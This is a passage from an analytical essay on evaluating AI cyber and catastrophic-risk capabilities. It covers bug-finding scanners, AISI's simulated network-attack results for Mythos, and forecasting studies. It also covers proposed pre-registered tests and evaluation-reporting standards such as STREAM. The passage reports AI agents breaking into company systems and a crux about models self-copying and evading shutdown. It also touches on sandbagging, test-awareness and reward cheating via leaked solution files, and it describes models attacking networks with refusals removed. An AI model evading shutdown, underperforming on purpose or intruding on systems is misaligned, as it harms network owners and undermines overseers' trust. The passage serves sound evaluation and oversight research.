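Fort replied with a better test in *System Over Model*, using a purpose-built scanner that works through every file in a program. A cheap model writes notes on each file and looks for flaws, then reviews each suspected flaw several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence. Six models, again with three runs each, found the FreeBSD flaw in the whole file in 13 of 18 runs. They wrongly reported it in the fixed file in only one run. The scanner was now 13 times as likely to report this flaw in the flawed file as in the fixed one, an improvement that came from changing the system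 around the models.

Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel in ten hours, using the smallest model OpenAI sold. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. Using coding assistants, Fort's team checked the 30 to 40 that looked most promising and reported several bugs to the developers. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one, and their security team began investigating a 26-year-old memory error. The model fees for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests came to under $100.

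This substantially answers the objection about isolated code, because nobody had told the scanner where the new bugs were. It does not show that cheap models match Mythos. The low price leaves out the team's time, the prompts contained advice on common kinds of memory error, and nobody knows how many of the findings the team did not check were real flaws. Fort also expected the scanner to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full product had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

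The two companies were also describing different users. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers without security training had asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. AISLE's results depended on security experts who designed the scanner and judged its findings. The companies could therefore both be right, one about what a novice can do with Mythos and the other about what an expert can do with a cheap model. The difference may shrink now that anyone can run AISLE's published scanner, but a novice would still struggle to sort through hundreds of alarms.

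A working exploit helps with that sorting because it proves that a flaw is real. So Mythos's skill at exploitation could make it more useful for discovery, even if weaker models notice just as many flaws.

### Independent tests of exploitation

AISI has no product to sell and had access to Mythos before most outsiders. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Both models had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, so a larger token budget cannot explain the difference.

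In AISI's tests, the attacks started from inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Then AISI received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the older version had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the older Mythos.

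Some of the disagreement about Mythos came from this change of version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while others had used the stronger version that Glasswing companies received in April. People who called Mythos and GPT-5.5 equal were often right about the version of Mythos they had seen.

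The later version's lead on The Last Ones is not conclusive by itself. If it and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a result at least as favourable to Mythos as 6 to 3 would still happen about 18% of the time. Other models' failure to complete Cooling Tower and the results of tests with many more tasks strengthen the case for a real difference.

Saturated benchmarks caused further confusion. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both had near-perfect results on several older tests, which made them look equal, just as two mathematicians would look equal on a school arithmetic test.

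Newer tests left more room for models to improve their scores. In one of them, ExploitBench, the model is given descriptions of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and must exploit them with standard defences on. The test therefore measures how well a model can exploit flaws, but not how well it can find them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

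Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but even the low end of Mythos's interval is ahead of the trend.

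This settled the main question about exploitation by showing that Mythos Preview was a large advance on earlier models. The main sceptics came to accept this or had never denied it. Semgrep wrote in *Mythos* that the model's biggest advance was in producing exploits. In June Fort published *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, which claims that AISLE matches Mythos at discovery, but expressly not at writing exploits.

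Agreement was possible because several models had attempted the same tasks under similar conditions, and because a working exploit is hard to mistake for a failed one. Some questions about exploitation remain, especially how often such attacks would succeed against a network with alert defenders.

### Why discovery remained in dispute

The evidence on discovery also looked impressive, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of searching harder. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free use of its models, so companies were using a new model and searching much harder at the same time.

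Suppose a company used to spend $10,000 a month on AI scanning and found 10 flaws. With the new model it spends $40,000 a month and finds 35. The company is safer, but it now pays about $1,140 per flaw instead of $1,000. The new model might be no better than the old one, or it might be much better but working on code where the easy flaws are already gone. Epoch AI left open how much better Mythos is on a fixed budget, and thought its advantage in finding flaws was probably mostly that it produces fewer false positives and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

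Mosk's study, from November 2026, is the most careful analysis of the rise. It compares companies that had early access with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded companies, those with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they published. The number of high-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150%, so the increase was not limited to trivial ones. The number published had already nearly doubled in March, when the first partners had the model but Anthropic had not yet announced it, so publicity cannot have started the increase.

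The study shows that access to Mythos, together with everything that came with it, helped defenders find flaws. It does not isolate the model's effect, because the companies with access also received free credits and may have assigned more staff to the work. Mosk says the estimates measure the effect of access relative to the other AI tools companies could use. A company could use the result directly to decide whether to join a similar programme, but the result does not show whether cheaper models would have found the same flaws with the same money.

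AISLE's count of published vulnerabilities has the same weakness. Fort reported in June that AISLE and Anthropic each had three in FreeBSD, and that AISLE had five to Anthropic's one in one release of OpenSSL. The projects confirmed these flaws, and AISLE found its FreeBSD flaws after Anthropic had reported the one it showcased. But the counts don't account for how much each company spent or how hard it looked, and Anthropic still had many unpublished findings.

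### Tests that came close to a fair comparison

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three other models on six flaws linked to Mythos, holding nearly everything constant except the model. Each model received the right file for each flaw, the same instructions, tools and limits on time and tokens, and three attempts per flaw. The models found the intended flaw in six of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, a Claude model once, and the open model Kimi K2 never.

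When the models failed, they had usually settled early on some other suspicious code in the same file. This suggests that much of the work remains even when a model knows the right file, at least for models on a small budget. But David and Gervais could not include Mythos, so nobody knows how it would have done under the same limits. They also accept that the other models might do better with different elicitation.

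In August 2026 Semgrep was able to include Mythos in a benchmark. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on a common web flaw that lets one user open another user's records. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 real examples in four programs. Mythos found 20 of them (13.9%), ranking 15th of 17 configurations, while Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. Mythos did better on precision, the share of its reports that were correct, ranking fifth with 80%.

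Mythos's poor results cover only one type of flaw and come from an unequal test. Mythos was available only inside an Anthropic security product that looks for many kinds of flaw, while the other models received Semgrep's standard prompt. Semgrep also used an AI judge to score Mythos and a fixed matching rule for the others. The share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold can matter a great deal. Semgrep concedes that it cannot separate Mythos's performance from the effect of the product around it.

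### A comparison at a fixed budget

Researchers could settle the dispute over discovery by giving Mythos and several cheaper models the same code, budget and hints, and counting each model's false positives. The main design choices are which conditions to hold constant.

The code should contain unpublished flaws, to rule out memorised answers. Nobody would then have a complete list of the right answers, but the testers could pool every flaw that any model reported and ask the software's maintainers to judge the reports without knowing which model made each one. The pooled list would allow a fair comparison even if every model missed some flaws.

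The budget should be in dollars and should include the time people spend checking reports. Suppose each report takes an hour to check, which costs $100. A cheap model that costs $100 to run and produces 400 reports then costs $40,100 in total, while an expensive one that costs $5,000 to run and produces 40 reports costs $9,000. If both sets contain the same ten real flaws, the expensive model is far cheaper to use. But if the cheap model ranked all ten among its first 30 reports, checking only those would bring its total down to $3,100.

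The testers should try several budgets, because the model that does best at $1,000 may not do best at $100,000. They should also vary the hint, giving every model the whole program, then the right file, then the right function. Comparing these results would show how much AISLE's original help improved the results and whether Mythos needed less of it.

Each model should run both in a shared scaffold and in the best one its supporters can build. If the test used only the shared scaffold, critics could say it suited one model better, and using only specialised scaffolds would repeat Semgrep's problem. The runs also need repeating. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, by the security company Tenable, reports that the number and severity of Mythos's findings varied by as much as 30% between runs.

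If Fort is right, cheap models in a good scaffold will find about as many real flaws per dollar as Mythos. Someone who thinks Mythos is a large advance in discovery should expect it to find clearly more per dollar, or to find flaws that the cheap models miss even with ten times the budget. Both sides could write down these predictions before the runs begin. AISI would be well placed to run the experiment, since it has had access to Mythos and already plans to track how well AI systems find flaws in real software.

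## Whether evaluation results change sceptics' minds

Writing down predictions before a test is useful only if the result changes people's minds. In the Mythos dispute, the main sceptics accepted the evidence on exploitation, but that was a narrow question about one skill. People's views on whether AI will cause a catastrophe have been much harder to change. Researchers have asked people on both sides how much a capability evaluation would affect their views.

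### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

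Some readers blamed shallow engagement, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more support. It used adversarial collaboration, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The study recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about one. It called the first group sceptics, but "risk sceptics" is clearer because they doubted catastrophe rather than any particular test result.

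The median risk sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in moderated video calls, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The risk sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to policy responses to AI risk rather than to anything the other side had said.

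### What a crux is worth

A crux, in this study, is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast of catastrophe. Most would have an answer by 2030. For each crux, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their forecast would be after one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated what each forecast would have to be after a "no".

They scored each crux by its value of information, which is the average size of the change it would cause:

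VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here C is a "yes" on the crux and U is the catastrophe. D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) measures how far a new forecast *q* is from an old one *p*. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. They would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28% if AI did this and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. For them, the answer to the crux is worth about 2% as much as knowing whether the catastrophe will happen, which made it a good crux by the study's standards.

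A second measure is how much a crux would narrow the gap between two people. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models are capable of planning how to copy themselves, acquiring resources, and evading shutdown outside the laboratory. It was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a risk sceptic and a concerned participant, while the next best was the most useful for seven.

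The table shows the forecasts of the pair for whom this crux had its median value.

| | Risk sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining the pair's estimates gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the gap should shrink on average from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, a drop of about 5%. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which is probably why a plain weighted average of the two gaps gives about 21.7 instead.

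### Strong evidence or a small effect?

This could be good news for evaluations, since they are among the few things that would shift both groups' estimates, and nearly everyone agreed on the direction. Faster US economic growth would not have shifted the median person's estimate in either group. The risk sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. If evaluators found the three abilities, the median risk sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10.

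Less encouragingly, even the best shared crux would leave about 95% of the gap in place. For the pair in the table, a positive result would widen the gap in percentage points. The expected narrowing comes entirely from a null result, which would reassure the concerned participant but is also the kind of result that concerned people have most reason to doubt. The 19.4% may already reflect some of that doubt, but in 2030 the same person could still decide that the evaluators had used poor scaffolds.

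The effect is small partly because someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The study also counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For either to happen, a model with the three abilities would also have to cause harm, defeat every response and reach nearly everyone alive. Someone could therefore completely change their mind about what models can do and hardly change their forecast. This makes the study better evidence about disputes over catastrophe than about disputes over ability, where evaluations ought to change minds more.

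Nobody in the study saw a real evaluation result, and people do not always predict their own reactions well. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts because policymakers were paying attention to the issue. The sample was also small, and many of the cruxes were too close in value to rank reliably.

### A result closer to the question

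In 2025 METR and the institute ran a pilot with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They asked how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then imagined that evaluations had shown AI beating human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5.

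The choice of test mattered a great deal, because an evaluation can change minds only if its result would surprise someone. Both groups said they would learn little from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, since many of them already expected such scores by 2027.

The agreement also did not extend to forecasts of extreme events. METR asked about four, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% for each event and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when participants assumed that progress had become ten times as fast. METR calls these results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But they are consistent with the biology forecasts, in which a hypothetical fivefold advantage in the laboratory only roughly doubled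 the estimated risk of an outbreak.

### Why the same result leaves people apart

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same prior probabilities cannot knowingly disagree. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. People who disagree about AI also cannot easily settle the matter by deferring to whoever has the better forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

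People can also disagree about what a result means. The METR crux requires tests that "closely simulate real-world conditions", and the evaluators set their own standard for success. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought one version of a criterion was much harder than the rest and would take a team of human engineers to meet. The break-ins of 2026 raise similar problems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, they arguably acquired resources, but a "yes" also requires an evaluator to conclude that models can plan their own copying and evade shutdown.

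Even an undisputed "yes" could change people's views in different ways. One risk sceptic thought models might only barely have the abilities, and expected the news to prompt stronger precautions. A participant concerned about AI risk said a "yes" would be slightly reassuring, because it would show that evaluators were able to catch the problem.

Critics also question developers' motives, accusing them both of testing weakly to get a product cleared and of exaggerating its dangers to advertise it. Stenberg made the second accusation about Mythos. Both suspicions have some basis, since a developer can gain from an early release and from a reputation for building dangerously capable systems.

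A modest suspicion that the developer rigged a test can make its result much less persuasive. Suppose a hundred failures on the hospital network would otherwise lower a sceptic's probability that the model can break in from 50% to 9.5%. If the sceptic sees a 20% chance that the developer arranged for the test to find nothing, the probability falls only to 22%. A success that would otherwise raise the probability from 10% to 82% raises it only to 44% if the sceptic sees a 10% chance that the developer would have announced a success regardless.

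How a developer acts on a result is some evidence of its sincerity. OpenAI paused work on Astra because of its cyber tests, which a company is unlikely to do just for publicity, though it released the model within a month of the first announcement. Independent testers have interests too, since they depend on developers for access. Motives are a reason to discount a tester's report, but a much weaker reason to discount a success that a distrustful outsider has reproduced. A sceptic who treats every null result from a developer as a cover-up and every positive result as advertising can learn nothing from that developer's tests and needs results from a different tester.

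Who runs a test may matter more than the details of the test. Of the 2030 questions in the 2023 study, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted had changed their minds. The median risk sceptic would not have changed their forecast at all if leading alignment researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control, had halved their own forecasts of catastrophe.

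### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Two people who expect to argue about a test result can agree on the conditions before anyone knows the result. Suppose a hospital's security officer thinks a model can break into hospital networks and that earlier tests missed this. A software engineer thinks it can't, and that its earlier successes came from hints and planted flaws. They agree to test whether someone with $10,000, a way around the model's refusals and no hacking skill could use it to break into a small hospital's network.

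| Condition | What they write down |
|---|---|
| Model version | One named version with refusals removed, which the developer keeps so that others can repeat the test |
| Networks | 20 new ones from an outside firm, with working alarms, each of which a human hacker has managed to enter |
| Budget | $500 per network, for as many attempts as that buys |
| Permitted help | One page of general instructions, with no hints about particular machines |
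| Control for a null result | The testers must first recover at least 9 of 10 hidden abilities in models the officer has chosen |
| Control for a positive result | Novices with free hacking tools and an older model try the same networks |

The officer wants a fixed minimum budget and the hidden abilities, because both make it harder to blame a failure on the testers. The engineer wants new networks, alarms and no hints. The comparison with novices is judged separately because it measures uplift. If the novices do as well as the model, the engineer can accept that the model has the ability and still deny that it adds much danger.

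They also have to say how likely each result would be. Suppose they agree that a capable model would break into 40% of such networks if properly elicited, while an incapable or badly elicited one would break into 5%. They put the chance of adequate elicitation at 80% if the testers pass the control. They also estimate a 5% chance that the test has an unnoticed flaw, such as a leaked answer, that would give any model at least six successes. The officer starts out 80% sure that the model is capable, and the engineer 10% sure.

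| Networks broken into | Officer's probability afterwards | Engineer's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 45% | 2% |
| 2 to 5 | 70% | 6% |
| 6 or more | 98% | 61% |

After a null result the officer thinks the model is probably incapable, and after six successes the engineer thinks it is probably capable, though neither result brings the two into full agreement. Two to five successes change their views little, and they should say so beforehand so that neither claims such a result as a victory.

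They can also agree on a second test, run by a different team with its own scaffold and new networks. A second null result would lower the officer's estimate to about 14%, while a second result of six or more would raise the engineer's to about 96%. These figures assume that no fault in the first test affects the second, so the officer and the engineer should each nominate an observer to look for shared faults. An observer whom other officers or engineers trust may persuade more people than the numbers do.

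The eight-week biology trial shows, on a larger scale, the benefit of writing down predictions in advance. The forecasters could not claim afterwards to have expected so few people in the AI group to finish. An agreement could also set in advance the success rate that should cause alarm. Righetti expected people to dispute that rate even in a gold-standard trial.

### Objections to agreements

People may still reinterpret the result. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had tried such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's idea held, which is progress even though nobody conceded. A written agreement also helps people outside the dispute. If the officer promised to treat one success in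 20 as reassuring and later calls it meaningless, a hospital deciding how worried to be can see that the officer changed the standard.

A harder problem is that negotiation can spoil the test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that experiments on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only peripheral matters. Some theories also need extra assumptions to make a prediction, so their supporters have little confidence in it. The officer and the engineer could make the same mistake by agreeing on an easy network that neither thinks resembles a hospital's. They would do better to each design half of the networks and report the results for each half separately, although ten networks give a less certain answer than 20.

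The model may also be out of date before the test ends, as happened in the biology trial. A success tends to remain informative, because a newer model from the same developer can usually do what the old one did. But a null result may no longer hold for a new model, or even for the same model with a better scaffold, so the agreement should say when a null result expires. The officer might accept it for six months, or until someone publishes a scaffold that clearly improves scores on similar tasks.

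Finally, the most committed sceptics may refuse to take part. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants partly for being collaborative, and even those participants converged very little. A critic may lack the time or distrust whoever is paying, so refusing does not prove bad faith. The organisers can publish the draft conditions and ask the critic what is wrong with them, or let the critic choose a stand-in. If the critic names a fault, such as too small a budget, the organisers can fix it before the test without needing the critic's signature.

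## Which reporting practices make a conclusion harder to discount

Most people who have to judge a test result had no say in its conditions. They read the developer's report, often after the model is on sale. If the developer does not state how many attempts the model had or which tools it could use, readers cannot tell a careful null result from a careless one.

### What developers left out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things a developer should report about a benchmark for chemical or biological dangers. These cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's scores, comparison scores, and the reasoning from results to conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

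In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the list to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of the time. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion.

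Some of the omissions could mislead a reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which looks like no progress. It had used a format with one right answer per question. When the test's makers later required models to pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other studies, and the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. (On the virology test the experts had taken the harder format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

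All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard, though they sent the companies their assessments for comment. They also found that 16 of the 23 items they counted had been partly met by at least one company, so each company could improve its reports just by copying the others.

An incomplete report can still justify its conclusion, but critics say the companies' reports mostly fail to support their claims of safety. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but did not explain why it judged that they had not yet reached that point when their scores often matched or beat those of experts. Google DeepMind did not say whether it thought Gemini was weaker than an expert or safe even if stronger. For one set of three simulated networks, Anthropic said only that Claude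 Opus 4 had generally done better than an earlier model, which had already passed two of them. The companies may have been right about all these models, but readers could not tell from the scores.

Some reports from 2026 are better. Anthropic put results for its September models with and without the public safeguards in one table, and described how it had searched Mythos 5's transcripts for deliberate underperformance. These are single examples, so they don't show how common good reporting has become.

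### Which model, and how hard the testers tried

Under STREAM, a developer states which version it tested, whether that is the version it released, and which safeguards were on. If it tested only an earlier version, it estimates how much that version's abilities differ from those of the released one. It also reports whether testers tried to get around the safeguards, how long they spent trying, and how many questions the model refused. Readers can then tell whether a low score might reflect refusals.

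Scores with and without safeguards are both useful because they are relevant to different dangers. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) asked several models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, keeping the questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report with only the chemistry scores would make the two models look equally dangerous. But o1's chemistry ability still matters if someone steals its weights or finds a way around its training, and a report with only the refusal rates would hide that ability.

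A sceptic can still object that removing the safeguards damaged the model, and this does seem to happen. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. When a model is tested both ways, the higher score is therefore the better guide to what it can do.

To meet STREAM's minimum standard for elicitation, a developer must list how testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and which tools and scaffold the model had. For full credit, the developer also describes how it designed the prompts, what data it used for any fine-tuning, and the limits on tokens and time. A reader can compare the list with known techniques and ask about any that are missing, but the list does not show whether the testers used each technique well.

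A graph of the score against the token budget is more informative than a single score. If the curve is flat over the last tenfold increase in tokens, the graph answers the objection that testing stopped too soon. For a null result, though, the graph has to show partial progress, because the success rate would be zero at every budget even if the model were getting closer to succeeding. Suppose the model never fetches the file, but enters an average of 1.2 of the hospital simulation's five machines with 1 million tokens, 1.9 with 10 million and 2.6 with 100 million. Each tenfold increase adds 0.7 of a machine, so a bigger budget might well lead to a success. If the averages were instead 2.5, 2.6 and 2.6, a sceptic would need some other reason to expect one. Either curve applies only to the scaffold tested, and a better scaffold could produce a different curve.

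Developers can vary other conditions in the same way. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and the best of five answers counts. The last step changes two things at once, so even this example of good reporting doesn't show which of them mattered more.

### Counting every attempt

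If testers try ten prompts and report only the best score, luck will inflate it. Suppose the model succeeds on 30% of tasks with any of the ten prompts. On a test of 20 tasks, the best of the ten scores will average about 46%. A sceptic would be right to ask how many prompts the testers tried before reporting a positive result. A sceptic may also worry that a developer reporting a null result ran the test several times and left out the run in which the model succeeded.

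The usual remedy is to tune the prompts on some tasks and measure the final score on others. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside testers. *Best Practice* recommends using two to five items for exploration, then roughly 70% to 80% of the test for tuning and 20% to 30% for the reported score. It also recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect.

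Keeping a final set of networks out of tuning protects a positive result better than a null one. With 20 simulated hospital networks, a final set of 20% to 30% would contain only four to six, and failing once on each of five networks is compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. Tuning on every network would also make a null result more convincing to a sceptic, because over-tuning can only raise the score. The testers could therefore also report successes and failures from the tuning runs, clearly labelled.

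The AI Security Institute's checklist for elicitation experiments includes a baseline, a pilot study and a search for egregious failures. Its researchers report which techniques helped and which did not. They do this mainly to save colleagues from repeating the work, but it would also help an outsider judge how widely they had searched for effective techniques.

A count also needs a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

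Outsiders cannot easily check that a developer has counted everything, but transcripts help because they show what happened in each run. The International Network's guidance tells testers to keep full logs of what the model received, wrote and did, and to record the versions of the model and test code. Testers should read the failed runs for formatting errors and subtle refusals, and the successful ones for cheating, such as finding a solution file left in the test environment. They should also report when a model writes that it thinks it is being tested.

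A conclusion is harder to discount when a reviewer, rather than the developer, picks the transcripts at random. If a fault such as garbled commands affected 10% of a thousand failed runs, a reviewer who chose 20 at random would have an 88% chance of seeing it. A developer's own selection gives no such assurance. But transcripts, however well chosen, show only what the model did with the scaffold it had, so a critic can still object that a different scaffold would have worked.

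### Something to compare the score with

A model's score of 60% on a biology test means little unless the reader knows how well people do on the same test. Under STREAM, a developer that uses a human comparison should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, what they could look up and what motivated them. These details mostly help answer sceptics of positive results, who can object that the experts were easy to beat because they were tired, unpaid and had only ten minutes per question. Even a model that beats well-paid experts on a written test may not be much help in a laboratory.

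Null results need a positive control, which is evidence that the same elicitation would have worked on a capable model. None of the 28 items on the STREAM checklist covers this, so a developer could satisfy them all without providing that evidence. A positive control seems the most useful item to add. A developer could report how many planted abilities its team recovered and whether a stronger model passed the same test with the same scaffold, though planted abilities may not resemble natural ones.

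### What would have changed the conclusion

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would count as strong evidence that an ability is present or absent, and whether they decided this before the test. In their example, a score below 60%, the level of undergraduate science students, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, because the questions are multiple choice and much easier than real laboratory work. A developer that writes this down beforehand cannot dismiss the test as too easy after the model passes.

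A conclusion usually rests on several tests, so the developer should also state what combination of results would have reversed it. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a company that will raise its risk rating if the model meets three of five conditions, such as beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks or raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. The company files these conditions with government institutes before testing. Reed and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but not how they would combine. They accept that a company may want to weigh the evidence as a whole, and suggest that it publish an indicative set of results, which it can later revise if it explains why.

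A company can still set conditions that no plausible model would meet, but publishing them at least lets others criticize them before the result is known.

Many doubts concern things that a score can't show, so a good report also lists its assumptions. The hospital test's report might assume that the attackers have no better scaffold than the testers and that the model was not holding back. The developer can write beside each assumption what would overturn it, such as a published scaffold that doubles the score. Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card does something similar for assumptions about what a score measures. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 listed the assurances METR had received from OpenAI on matters it could not check itself, and explained why it had wanted each one. A reader who distrusts OpenAI can see which parts of METR's conclusion depend on those assurances.

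Listing assumptions makes an argument more specific, so someone who doubts one of them can ask for evidence on it. However, listing an assumption does not make it true, and a long list may only give a sceptic more to reject.

Conclusions about ability also go out of date. Under STREAM, a developer predicts how much the model's performance might improve with better scaffolds and tools over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if it releases the weights. It could also give the conclusion an expiry date, which would answer the objection that attackers will have better methods next year, provided that the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model.

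McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report how long their teams had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about how to interpret them. Most companies will dislike publishing that a team had two days or that a reviewer dissented, but a reader would learn a lot from either fact.

### Who ran the test, and with what access

All these practices depend on the honesty of the report's writer, which is a reason to want outside testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes three uses for them: confirming a developer's results, testing the same claim by independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation catches errors and dishonesty, but a tester who reruns the developer's test with the same scaffold will repeat the test's blind spots. A sceptic of a null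 result should therefore care more about independent methods.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological dangers, has published the principles it follows. They expand on AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio requests a version of each model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its public report if it thinks its access was insufficient. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and write-up. Some companies pay the costs of its tests, but it accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether this materially affects its conclusions.

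SecureBio also keeps some tasks private. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, the answers may have leaked. This check mainly guards against false positives. For null results, the important item on SecureBio's list is the version of the model without safeguards, which a tester may request but not get. The list does not include permission to fine-tune the model, although fine-tuning was the most effective check on hidden abilities in several of the experiments with locked models. Without that permission, an outside tester has less evidence against sandbagging.

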